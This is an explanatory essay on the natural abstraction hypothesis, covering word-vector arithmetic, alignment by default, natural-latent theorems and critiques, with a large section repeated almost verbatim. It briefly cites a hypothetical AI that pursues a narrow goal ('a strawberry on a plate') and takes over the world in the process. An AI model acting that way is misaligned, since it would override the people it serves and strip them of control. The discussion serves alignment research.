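# The natural abstraction hypothesis and the evidence from word-vector arithmetic and interpretable directions

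## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts such as tree, gear, temperature and person come mostly from the world rather than from human brains, needs or languages. According to the hypothesis, physical systems have compact summaries that help almost anything that has to make predictions, so very different learners arrive at roughly the same concepts. Those learners include artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal values.

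John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want), has developed the idea since about 2020, mostly in online essays. It is related to two older questions. Philosophers dispute whether there are "natural kinds", categories that follow the structure of nature rather than human convention. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks ask whether separately trained networks learn the same features, a question they call universality.

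An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops nearly all the detail and keeps whatever helps to predict things far away from it. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, uses a gear as an example. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle of rotation. His other stock example is a gas, modeled as balls bouncing around in a sealed box. Any small uncertainty about the balls' starting positions grows with each collision, until those positions no longer help to predict anything. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful because they don't change, and together they form the abstraction behind the ideal gas law.

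"Far away" can mean distant in space or later in time. The details that drop out do have effects, but noise swamps those effects along the way. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a tree. The exact position of each molecule in the trunk has some influence on the air around it, but the random motion of the air hides that influence before it reaches an observer.

This is also why he expects learners to agree. A perfect physics simulation could do without abstractions, because it would track every molecule. A learner with a realistic amount of memory can't do that for a forest, so it has to keep some information and drop the rest. If only a few quantities carry information over a distance, the learners that predict well will be the ones that keep those quantities. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth extended the argument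 from predicting to acting. He argued that anyone who wants to influence distant things has to do it through the same few quantities, since nothing else gets that far.

### The parts of the hypothesis

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, far fewer numbers suffice to state what matters far away than to describe the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these short summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech.
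- Convergence: many different kinds of learner come to use roughly the same summaries.

Abstractability is the least contentious of these, and some version of it has to be true for science to work. Billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a hill, yet controlling about a dozen of them gives a repeatable result. Wentworth also tested abstractability in a toy model. According to a summary in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he built a random network of variables with simple linear effects and random noise, and found that between 3 and 10 numbers captured the whole relationship between two well-separated regions of 110 variables each. That is decent evidence for abstractability in networks of that sort, but it isn't evidence for human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network.

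In slides for a talk, Wentworth claims only that *most* human concepts are natural abstractions, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute the human-compatibility claim. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (McDougall, 2021) describes his quick test, by which a concept is likely to qualify if people can usually work out what you mean from a few examples, without a formal definition, as they easily can with "tree".

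Convergence, the claim that matters most for comparing minds, concerns the structures a system uses internally. A reader asked Wentworth whether it would be enough for different learners to make the same predictions and recommend the same actions, and he said no. Two systems can behave identically while having nothing in common inside. In an extreme case he gave Filan, a system could encrypt all its inputs, decrypt its answers on the way out and behave optimally, yet look like pure noise in the middle. So good behaviour alone can't guarantee convergence. Wentworth guesses that the process that produces a learner (evolution, or the small repeated corrections that train a neural network) favours solutions that still work when the data change a little, and that such solutions rely on natural abstractions.

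He acknowledges that he doesn't know which learners the claim covers. In 2021 he said the answer has something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense of "evolution" broad enough to include the training of neural networks. This is a weakness, because until someone defines the class of learners, a defender can always explain away one that fails to converge by saying the claim doesn't cover it.

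The convergence claim also combines several claims that could fail separately. One is that different learners draw on the same set of abstractions. You might track a gear's speed while I track its temperature, but neither of us tracks the motion of one particular atom inside it.

The hypothesis also claims that these abstractions are roughly discrete. Suppose a gear has rotation speed ω and temperature T. A learner could in principle track only a blend such as ω^α · T^β, and varying α and β would give a continuum of blends, each keeping slightly different information. According to the hypothesis, real learners track ω, T, or both, rather than different blends along that continuum.

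The hypothesis also claims that any sufficiently general learner can acquire any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but they'd pick it up almost at once if they saw some. If the same is true of AI, an advanced system might have unfamiliar concepts that people could still learn, except for any that are too big for a human brain.

The last claim is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to this class of learners. This doesn't imply that humans use every natural abstraction. There may be many that no human has yet had a use for.

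Discreteness matters because, if it holds, you only have to point at a concept approximately, since there is nothing else nearby that you could have meant. Wentworth's main argument for it is that people learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if every word had many almost identical candidate meanings. One reader objected that concepts ought to shift a little whenever a learner's goals, senses or training shift a little. Wentworth replied with a picture of data points in six clumps. Different algorithms will draw the edges of the clumps slightly differently, and some will find two rows or three columns instead of six clumps, but none will find something a third of the way between six and two. That's a fair reply for data that come in clumps, but experiments are needed to show whether the world's data do in the areas people care about.

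### One right set of concepts, or several workable ones?

John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's 2021 post, suggested that people were conflating two hypotheses. The "useful" version is that compact summaries exist and work well for prediction, and that there are few enough of them that an AI system which learns a wide range of concepts will probably learn ours too. The "unique" version is that each phenomenon has one natural description, which both humans and machines will find. Maxwell accepted the useful version and rejected the unique one, partly because competing schools of thought persist within a single science.

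If the unique version is true, anyone who finds a concept of trees inside a machine has found the human concept, but if only the useful version is true, they still have to check which of the machine's concepts, if any, matches the human one.

Cultural differences are the obvious evidence. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a third "reference" island and tracking its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, but it can't be, since it is sometimes entirely imaginary. McDougall thinks such cases count against the unique version of the hypothesis but much less against the useful version, since the two traditions of navigation may have chosen different abstractions from the same set. Wentworth argues similarly about values: an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would lack the concept of a tree,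 rather than have a slightly different one. Abstractions also depend on what a learner can observe. In an example from *Abstractions are not Natural*, a system with a black-and-white camera cannot learn "blue".

### Vectors, word vectors and directions

Most of the evidence about what machines have learned comes from neural networks. If a network has concepts, they are somewhere in its numbers, and finding them takes a little geometry.

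A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the corner of the sheet to that point. Three hundred numbers specify a point in a 300-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. A word vector, also called a word embedding, is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a word. The program Word2Vec produces these lists without being told what any word means. It goes through a large amount of text, records which words tend to occur together, and condenses this into perhaps 200 or 300 numbers per word (Netherlands eScience Center, 2019).

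Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) famously showed in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that you can do arithmetic with these lists. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". More generally, they found that each relationship between words had its own characteristic offset, meaning the difference between two word vectors.

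"Close" usually refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose each word has an invented vector of two numbers, with man = (1, 4), woman = (1, 1), king = (5, 4) and queen = (6, 2). Then king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 4 − 4 + 1) = (5, 1). The cosine similarity between (5, 1) and queen is (5×6 + 1×2) / (√26 × √40), or about 0.99. For king it is 0.89, for woman 0.83 and for man 0.43, so queen is the nearest of the four. The offset from man to woman is (0, −3) and the offset from king to queen is (1, −2). These aren't equal, but they point in similar directions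 (cosine 0.89), so the four words form roughly a parallelogram. You could read the first number as roughly royalty and the second as roughly maleness. In real word vectors, a property rarely matches a single coordinate and is typically a direction that combines many of them.

The same vocabulary applies to larger networks. An activation is the vector of numbers inside a network while it processes a particular input. A direction is a fixed vector in that space along which one property varies, and the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how much of the property is present. Wentworth already relied on this idea in *Alignment By Default*, where he observed that many networks trained without labels represented the concept "tree" as a single neuron, a single channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places), or a direction in the activations of a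 few neurons. A model can predict well without representing "tree" so simply. Wentworth thought "tree" was a natural abstraction because many networks with different designs and datasets represented it simply anyway.

### Why alignment researchers care

People care about things like trees, cars and each other, and rarely about quantum fields, so they are bound to instruct AI systems in terms of high-level concepts. If a system's concepts were completely different, it would be hard to tell it what to do and to check what it was doing. The hypothesis, if true, makes both problems much easier. Wentworth's research plan depends on it. In *The Plan* (2023), he hopes to understand abstraction well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts, find a suitable one, and redirect the system towards it. According to *The Plan* (2025), work in 2023 and 2024 went mostly into natural latents, a mathematical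 condition under which one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's.

The most optimistic use of the idea is "alignment by default", which Wentworth set out in August 2020. People train a large network purely to predict. If human values are a natural abstraction, or close to one, the network ends up with a simple internal representation of them. People then train a second system on rough data about what humans want, and let it draw on the first network. The easiest way for the second system to score well may be to use the first network's existing representation of human values. In that case it would be aligned without anyone having solved alignment in general.

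He proposed alignment by default but expected it to fail. He gave the first stage about a 70% chance of success, and the second 10–20% if the first succeeded. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of roughly 10% in the short term. His long-term estimate was maybe half that.

Wentworth later changed his account of what the 70% was about. The 2020 essay describes it as the chance of a simple embedding of human values. Commenting on McDougall's post, he said that the claim concerned the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, and that he would now put at least 85% on it. He was less certain that the values themselves are a natural abstraction. In McDougall's example, nearly everyone may well share the concept of liberty, but people differ widely over how much of it to trade for other things. Wentworth gave that kind of disagreement between cultures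 as his main reason for doubting that values are natural abstractions. I think the 85% is the figure most open to misuse, because it is about the inputs to human values and not the values themselves.

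## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts such as tree, gear, temperature and person come mostly from the world, rather than from human brains, needs or languages. According to the hypothesis, physical systems have compact summaries that help almost anything that has to make predictions, so very different learners arrive at roughly the same concepts. These learners include artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal values.

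John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), has developed the hypothesis since about 2020, mostly in online essays. It is related to older questions in two fields. Philosophers dispute whether there are "natural kinds", categories that follow the structure of nature rather than human convention. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks ask whether separately trained networks learn the same features, a question they discuss as "universality".

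In the natural abstraction hypothesis, an abstraction is a summary of a system that drops nearly all the detail and keeps whatever helps predict things far away from it. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of a gear, which is made of an enormous number of atoms. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, someone needs only the gear's angle of rotation. His other stock example is a gas, pictured as balls bouncing around in a box. Any small uncertainty about where the balls started grows with each collision, until their starting positions no longer help predict anything. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box don't change, so they remain useful for prediction, and they are the quantities behind the ideal gas law.

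"Far away" can mean distant in space or later in time. The details that drop out do have effects, but noise swamps those effects along the way. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gives the example of a tree. The exact position of each molecule in the trunk has some influence on its surroundings, but the random motion of the air drowns out that influence before it reaches an observer.

This is also why he expects learners to agree. A perfect physics simulation could do without abstractions, because it would track every molecule. A learner with a realistic amount of memory can't do that for a forest, so it has to keep some information and drop the rest. If only a few quantities carry information over a distance, the learners that predict well will be the ones that keep those quantities. Wentworth extended the argument to action in a 2022 interview with Filan, *Natural Abstractions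 with John Wentworth*, saying that anyone who wants to influence distant things has to do it through the same few quantities, since nothing else gets that far.

### The parts of the hypothesis

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, it takes far fewer numbers to state what matters far away than to describe the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these short summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech.
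- Convergence: many different kinds of learner come to use roughly the same summaries.

Abstractability is the least contentious of these, and some version of it has to be true for science to work. Billions of things could affect the speed of a sled on a hill, yet controlling about a dozen of them gives a repeatable result. Wentworth also tested abstractability in a toy model. According to a summary in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he built a random network of variables with simple linear effects and random noise, took two well-separated regions of 110 variables each, and found that 3 to 10 numbers captured the relationship between them. This is decent evidence for abstractability in such networks, but the experiment can't test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for pieces of a random network.

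In slides for a talk, Wentworth limits the human-compatibility claim to *most* human concepts, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, also describes Wentworth's quick check for whether a concept is likely to be a natural abstraction. The concept passes if people can usually work out what you mean from a few examples, without a formal definition, as they easily can with "tree".

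Convergence is the claim that matters most for comparing minds, and it concerns the structures a system uses internally. When a reader asked Wentworth whether it would be enough for different learners to make the same predictions and recommend the same actions, he said no, because two systems can behave identically while having nothing in common inside. As an extreme case, he told Filan that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and behave optimally, while everything in between looked like pure noise. Good behaviour alone therefore can't guarantee convergence, but Wentworth guesses that the process that produces a learner (evolution, or the small repeated corrections that train a neural network) favours solutions that still work when the data change a little, and that such solutions rely on natural abstractions.

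He admits he doesn't know which learners the claim covers. In 2021 he said that it has something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include the training of neural networks. This is a weakness, because until someone defines the class of learners, a defender can always explain away one that fails to converge by saying it falls outside the class.

The convergence claim also combines several claims that could fail separately. One is that learners draw their abstractions from a common set. One person might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but nobody tracks the motion of one particular atom inside it.

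The hypothesis also claims that the set of abstractions learners use is roughly discrete. Suppose a gear has rotation speed ω and temperature T. A learner could in principle track only a blend of the two, such as ω^α · T^β, and varying α and β would give a continuum of blends, each keeping slightly different information. The hypothesis claims that real learners instead track ω, T, or both separately.

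The hypothesis also claims that any sufficiently general learner can acquire any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but they'd pick it up almost at once if they saw some. If the same goes for AI, an advanced system might have concepts that are unfamiliar to people, but people could still learn any that weren't too big for a human brain.

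The remaining claim is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to this class of learners. This would not mean that humans use every natural abstraction, and there may be many that no human has yet had a use for.

If concepts are discrete, you only have to point at one approximately, because there is no similar concept nearby that you could have meant. Wentworth's main argument for discreteness is that people learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if every word had many almost identical candidate meanings. One reader objected that concepts ought to shift a little whenever a learner's goals, senses or training do. Wentworth replied with a picture of data points in six clumps. Different algorithms will draw the edges of the clumps slightly differently, and some will find two rows or three columns instead, but there is no smooth range of answers from six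 clumps to one. That's a fair reply for data that come in clumps, but we need experiments to find out whether the world's data do in the areas people care about.

### One right set of concepts, or several workable ones?

John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's 2021 post, suggested separating two hypotheses. The "useful" hypothesis is that compact summaries exist and work well for prediction, and that there are few enough of them that an AI system that learns a wide range of concepts will probably learn ours too. The "unique" hypothesis is that each phenomenon has one natural description, which humans and machines will both find. Maxwell accepted the useful hypothesis and rejected the unique one, partly because competing schools of thought persist within the sciences.

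If the unique version is true, anyone who finds a concept of trees inside a machine has found the human concept, but if only the useful version is true, they still have to check which of the machine's concepts, if any, matches the human one.

Cultural differences are the obvious evidence here. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a third "reference" island and tracking its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, but it can't be, because it is sometimes entirely imaginary. McDougall thinks cases like this count much more strongly against the unique version than against the useful one, since the two traditions of navigation may have chosen different abstractions from the same set. Wentworth argues something similar about values. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of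 a tree, but that lack of interest wouldn't lead it to form a slightly different concept instead. Concepts also depend on what a learner can observe. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of a system with a black-and-white camera, which can't learn "blue".

### Vectors, word vectors and directions

Most of the evidence about what machines have learned comes from neural networks. If a network has concepts, they are somewhere in its numbers, and finding them takes a little geometry.

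A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the corner of the sheet to that point. Three hundred numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. A word vector, or word embedding, is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a word. According to the Netherlands eScience Center (2019), the well-known program Word2Vec produces word vectors by going through a large amount of text, recording which words tend to occur together, and condensing this information into perhaps 200 or 300 numbers per word. Nobody tells the program what any word means. *Explaining Analogies Explained* (Allen, 2019) notes that one can also build word vectors without a neural network, directly from a table of how often words occur together.

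Famously, you can do arithmetic with these lists. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and got a result very close to the vector for "queen". More generally, they found that each relationship between words had a characteristic offset, or difference between the two words' vectors.

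"Close" usually refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose, as an invented example, that man = (1, 4), woman = (1, 1), king = (5, 4) and queen = (6, 2). Then king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 4 − 4 + 1) = (5, 1). The cosine similarity between (5, 1) and queen is (5×6 + 1×2) / (√26 × √40), or about 0.99. For king it is 0.89, for woman 0.83 and for man 0.43, so queen is the nearest of the four. The offset from man to woman, (0, −3), and the offset from king to queen, (1, −2), point in similar directions (cosine 0.89), so the four words roughly form a parallelogram.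 You could read the first number as something like royalty and the second as something like maleness. Real word vectors rarely have coordinates that are this easy to interpret, and a property typically corresponds to a direction that combines many coordinates.

The same terms apply to larger networks. An activation is the vector of numbers inside a network while it processes a particular input, such as a photograph or a sentence. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations along which one property varies, and the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how much of the property is present. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth observed that in whole classes of networks trained only to predict, the concept "tree" showed up as a single neuron, a single channel (a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different places), or a direction in the activations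 of a few neurons. He thought "tree" was a natural abstraction because many networks, across different designs and datasets, store it this simply even though a model can predict well without doing so.

### Why alignment researchers care

People care about trees, cars and each other, and rarely about quantum fields, so their instructions to an AI system will use high-level concepts. If the system's own concepts were completely different, it would be hard to tell it what to do or check what it was doing. Both tasks are much easier if the hypothesis is true. Wentworth's research plan draws on the hypothesis. In *The Plan* (2023), he hopes to understand abstraction well enough to search an AI's internal concepts for a suitable one and redirect the system towards it. According to *The Plan* (2025), work in 2023 and 2024 focused mostly on natural latents, a mathematical condition under which one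 learner's concept must translate into another's.

The most optimistic use of the idea is "alignment by default", which Wentworth set out in August 2020. First, people train a large network purely to predict. If human values are a natural abstraction, or close to one, the network ends up with a simple internal representation of them. Next, people train a second system, which can draw on this network, on rough data about what humans want. Using the existing representation of human values may be the easiest way for the second system to score well, in which case it would end up aligned without anyone having solved alignment in general.

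He proposed alignment by default but expected it to fail. He gave the first stage about a 70% chance of success and, if it succeeded, the second a 10–20% chance. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall estimate of roughly 10% in the short term. His long-term estimate was maybe half that.

Wentworth later gave a different account of what the 70% referred to. The 2020 essay describes it as the chance of a simple embedding of human values. Commenting on McDougall's post, he said that the claim concerned the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, and that he would now put at least 85% on it. He was less sure whether the values themselves are a natural abstraction. To take McDougall's example, nearly everyone may well share the concept of liberty, while people differ widely over how much of it to trade for other things. Wentworth said that his doubts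 about whether values are natural come mainly from arguments about differences in values between cultures.

Even a network with a perfect concept of human values need not act on it. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body contains that person's values in one sense, but it doesn't help anyone build a machine that pursues them. A simple representation of the values makes building one easier, but people still have to do it. Wentworth illustrates the remaining difficulty with an AI system optimising for "a strawberry on a plate". Even if people could specify that goal exactly enough for the system to produce a real strawberry on a real plate, the system might still take over the world in the process.

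Training on human feedback doesn't obviously close this gap. McDougall points out that a network able to represent human values can probably also represent what people *say* about their values, and if the training data consist of what people say, the concept of what they say fits the data better. Wentworth's scheme therefore requires data good enough to pick out human values but too noisy to reveal how people collected the data. He admitted that such data may not exist.

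### From king and queen to the hypothesis

The main statements of the natural abstraction hypothesis don't use the king and queen example as evidence, even though the program in it seems to have learned about gender and royalty on its own. McDougall's review of the evidence doesn't mention word vectors. It covers cultural differences, image classifiers that go by texture instead of shape, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and a neuron that responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". The nearest thing in the early discussion is a test that Kaj Sotala proposed under Wentworth's 2021 post. It would plot human brain activity and an AI's activations in one shared space, much as one can for English and Mandarin, to see whether the shapes match.

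*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) also cites as evidence that babies learn words from a few examples and that neural networks contain a great deal of structure people can interpret. It adds that engineers can graft parts of networks together or merge whole networks with some success. Along with a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, this suggests that different networks share internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the default.

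Wentworth told Filan that there are something like 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for deciding whether a digital image contains an apple, so finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. A baby needs only one or two, so something must narrow the options in advance. But the narrowing could come from the brain rather than the world, because the baby has the same kind of brain as the parent who says "apple".

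An argument that does start from king and queen has to establish five things:

1. The arithmetic is not an effect of scoring. "Queen" comes out because of where the vectors lie, and not because of the rules for choosing an answer.
2. It reflects regularities in text, and not a quirk of one algorithm.
3. Current language models, which are far larger and work differently, hold comparable directions and use them to produce their output.
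4. Networks that people trained independently hold the same directions.
5. These directions match human concepts, and would also arise without human-made data.

Someone could accept every claim about scoring, text and individual language models and still reject the hypothesis, because those claims might be true of only one family of programs. Agreement between independent networks bears on convergence, and a match with human concepts bears on human-compatibility. Nothing on the list tests abstractability, which is a claim about physical systems and needs evidence from physics or simulations.

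The condition about human-made data is needed because word vectors come from text that people wrote. A program that predicts such text well has to learn human concepts, whether or not they reflect natural divisions in the world. Maxwell made the same point about pictures. A system that learns to predict English captions along with the images has to learn the concepts of English. He considered this good news for alignment, and it may be. But it makes these systems harder to use as evidence for the hypothesis, because two networks trained on human text would share concepts with each other and with us even if those concepts were pure convention.

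King and queen are also an odd test case because monarchy is a human institution, whereas gears and gases don't depend on anyone's opinion. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought "tree" was much more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice" for this reason. But Wentworth agreed with the same commenter that a concept with no natural basis can become natural once influential enough agents use it, because it then helps to predict what happens far away. "Queen" plausibly qualifies by that standard, though only for a learner whose data come from a world with queens.

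## Under what conditions must two learners share a concept?

Two learners can make the same predictions without sharing any concepts, as Wentworth's example of the encrypting system shows. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published conditions under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* treats a concept as a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains how the observed quantities are related. Intelligence is a typical example, since it can only be measured through proxies such as test scores. The paper argues that even a ball is a latent, which a toddler infers from a stream of sights and touches.

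Suppose Alice and Bob see 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and use them to predict the next 1,000. Alice's model has one latent variable, the bias, which she estimates from the first batch. Bob's model has no notion of bias. He keeps the full record of the first batch and a rule that turns such records into predictions. If his rule is right, his predictions match Alice's exactly, and nobody could tell from the predictions alone which of them has the concept of bias.

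### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign probabilities to everything and update them correctly. Each has a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which you can picture as two regions of space or two moments in time. They agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but their models may use different latent variables.

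Mediation means that a latent Λ accounts for everything the observables have to do with each other. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because earlier rolls help predict later ones only by revealing the bias. Alice's latent and Bob's must both satisfy this mediation condition.

Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from either observable alone:

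Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ can be any calculations that work. Suppose you cut a picture of a bike into small patches. The bike's colour is redundant if you can tell it from any single patch.

Each condition is easy to meet on its own. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, since once you know X₁ you can learn nothing more about it from X₂. A constant latent is trivially redundant. Meeting both with one latent is much harder, because it has to contain everything the observables share and nothing that only one of them contains.

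A natural latent is a variable that you can estimate from any sufficiently large part of a system and that, once known, makes distant parts independent of each other. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas has nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help you predict the state of a distant one.

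### Why natural latents translate

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Once you fix the value of a mediator Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. But you can compute a redundant latent Λ′ from either one and get the same answer, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. This is only possible if Λ′ doesn't vary once Λ is fixed, so knowing Λ is enough to know Λ′.

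Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent. Alice's is a mediator and Bob's is redundant, so hers determines his. His also determines hers, by the same argument with the roles swapped. The two latents may look different, but each converts exactly into the other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Alice can't choose Bob's latent, so she wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of his, whichever one he uses. According to the translatability theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if hers is a natural latent, provided that Bob's latent mediates and his predictions match hers.

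The "if" half follows directly from the main theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, the guarantee has to cover every mediator Bob might pick, including X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent already mediates, so it is natural.

The theorem guarantees only that Bob has the information needed to work out the bias, not that he has the concept in any ordinary sense. When Bob picks X₁, he keeps the full record of coin flips and has no notion of bias. The theorem still covers him because somebody could work out the bias from his records, to a good approximation, even if he never does.

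Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners should tend to converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system with a bottleneck between its inputs and its predictions should tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. I find this plausible, but they haven't proved it, and a learner with plenty of spare memory has less need to use a natural latent.

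### How close is close enough?

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorems also come with error terms, measured in bits. The entropy H(A | B) is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions you would still need to ask to pin down A once you know B. If it is zero, B determines A. The redundancy error ε_red is the most entropy the redundant latent has left once you know one observable. The mediation error ε_med is the amount of information the observables still carry about each other once you know the mediator. For two observables, the main theorem becomes:

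H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol starts out considering every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, so ε_med is 0. The first batch's majority is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same one. The two majorities differ mainly when the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the majority is in doubt for about 6% of the possible biases. For those biases, it is close to a coin toss, with about one bit of uncertainty. That suggests an error of roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines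 the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The approximate natural latent is the coin's bias, since either batch gives a good estimate of it. The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and you couldn't predict that from knowing only that most flips are heads.

With only two flips of the coin, there is no natural latent. Redundancy would require f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) every time. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so f₁ and f₂ must both equal the same constant. A constant latent gives no information about the flips, so it can't mediate between them, because a head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

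An error in bits means little until you compare it with the amount of information the observables share. Two flips, for example, share only about 0.08 bits, so a latent that never varies counts as an approximate natural latent with an error of 0.08 bits, even though it captures none of what the flips share.

### The telephone theorem and its critics

Wentworth's earlier telephone theorem concerns information that passes along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. Each stage depends only on the one before, so information about the start can get lost but can't come back. The amount that remains never rises and can't drop below zero, so it has to level off. Far enough along the chain, neighbouring stages give nearly the same probabilities for the starting state M₁:

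P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) for large n

Wentworth took this theorem as support for the idea that distant parts of the world interact only through short summaries. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who wrote out a full proof in 2023, objected that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary and also holds for a chain that passes on every detail. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and claimed too much.

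They also objected that the theorem describes an infinite limit, while useful abstractions work at finite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information reaches another galaxy. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran into the same problem with a related theorem about redundant information, which required infinitely many variables. He wanted to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed about the limits, and later said the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems do fix this, because they work with as few as two observables and give explicit error bounds.

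Soares's second complaint was that another of Wentworth's theorems assumed a short summary of the data existed, when the thing to explain was why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems". The 2025 paper narrows the gap by stating when an exact natural latent exists: the observables must have some quantity that always matches between them, and must be independent once you know it. But it doesn't establish how often such quantities occur in the world. Soares guessed that there are a great many natural abstractions if the definition is loose enough to include windows, and that a mind's design, training and goals determine which ones it uses. If he is right, the "useful" version of the hypothesis could hold even though the "unique" version fails.

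The objection about encoding matters most for neural networks. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that information theory ignores how hard it is to extract information. If you scramble a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the result still contains all the original information, but nobody can use it. Wentworth agreed completely and said encoding had become his main topic. The 2025 theorems don't resolve the objection, because they guarantee only that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, and that function could be too hard to compute in practice.

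The reviewers also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments to learn things rather than to produce an impressive defence. That's a reasonable way to do research, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. The 2025 paper contains no new experiments either, and its only numerical example is the coin.

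### Do a person and a language model meet the assumptions?

The translatability theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on what the observables are and to make the same predictions about them. Either condition may fail when Alice is a person and Bob is a language model.

The first condition is that the two learners make the same predictions. Latents depend on the environment a learner has observed, and *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that language models have mostly observed human-generated text, not the physical world. Even if the comparison is restricted to text, which both have seen, a person and a model won't give every continuation of a sentence the same probability. The theorem doesn't allow for even small disagreements of this kind, because its error terms cover only mediation and redundancy.

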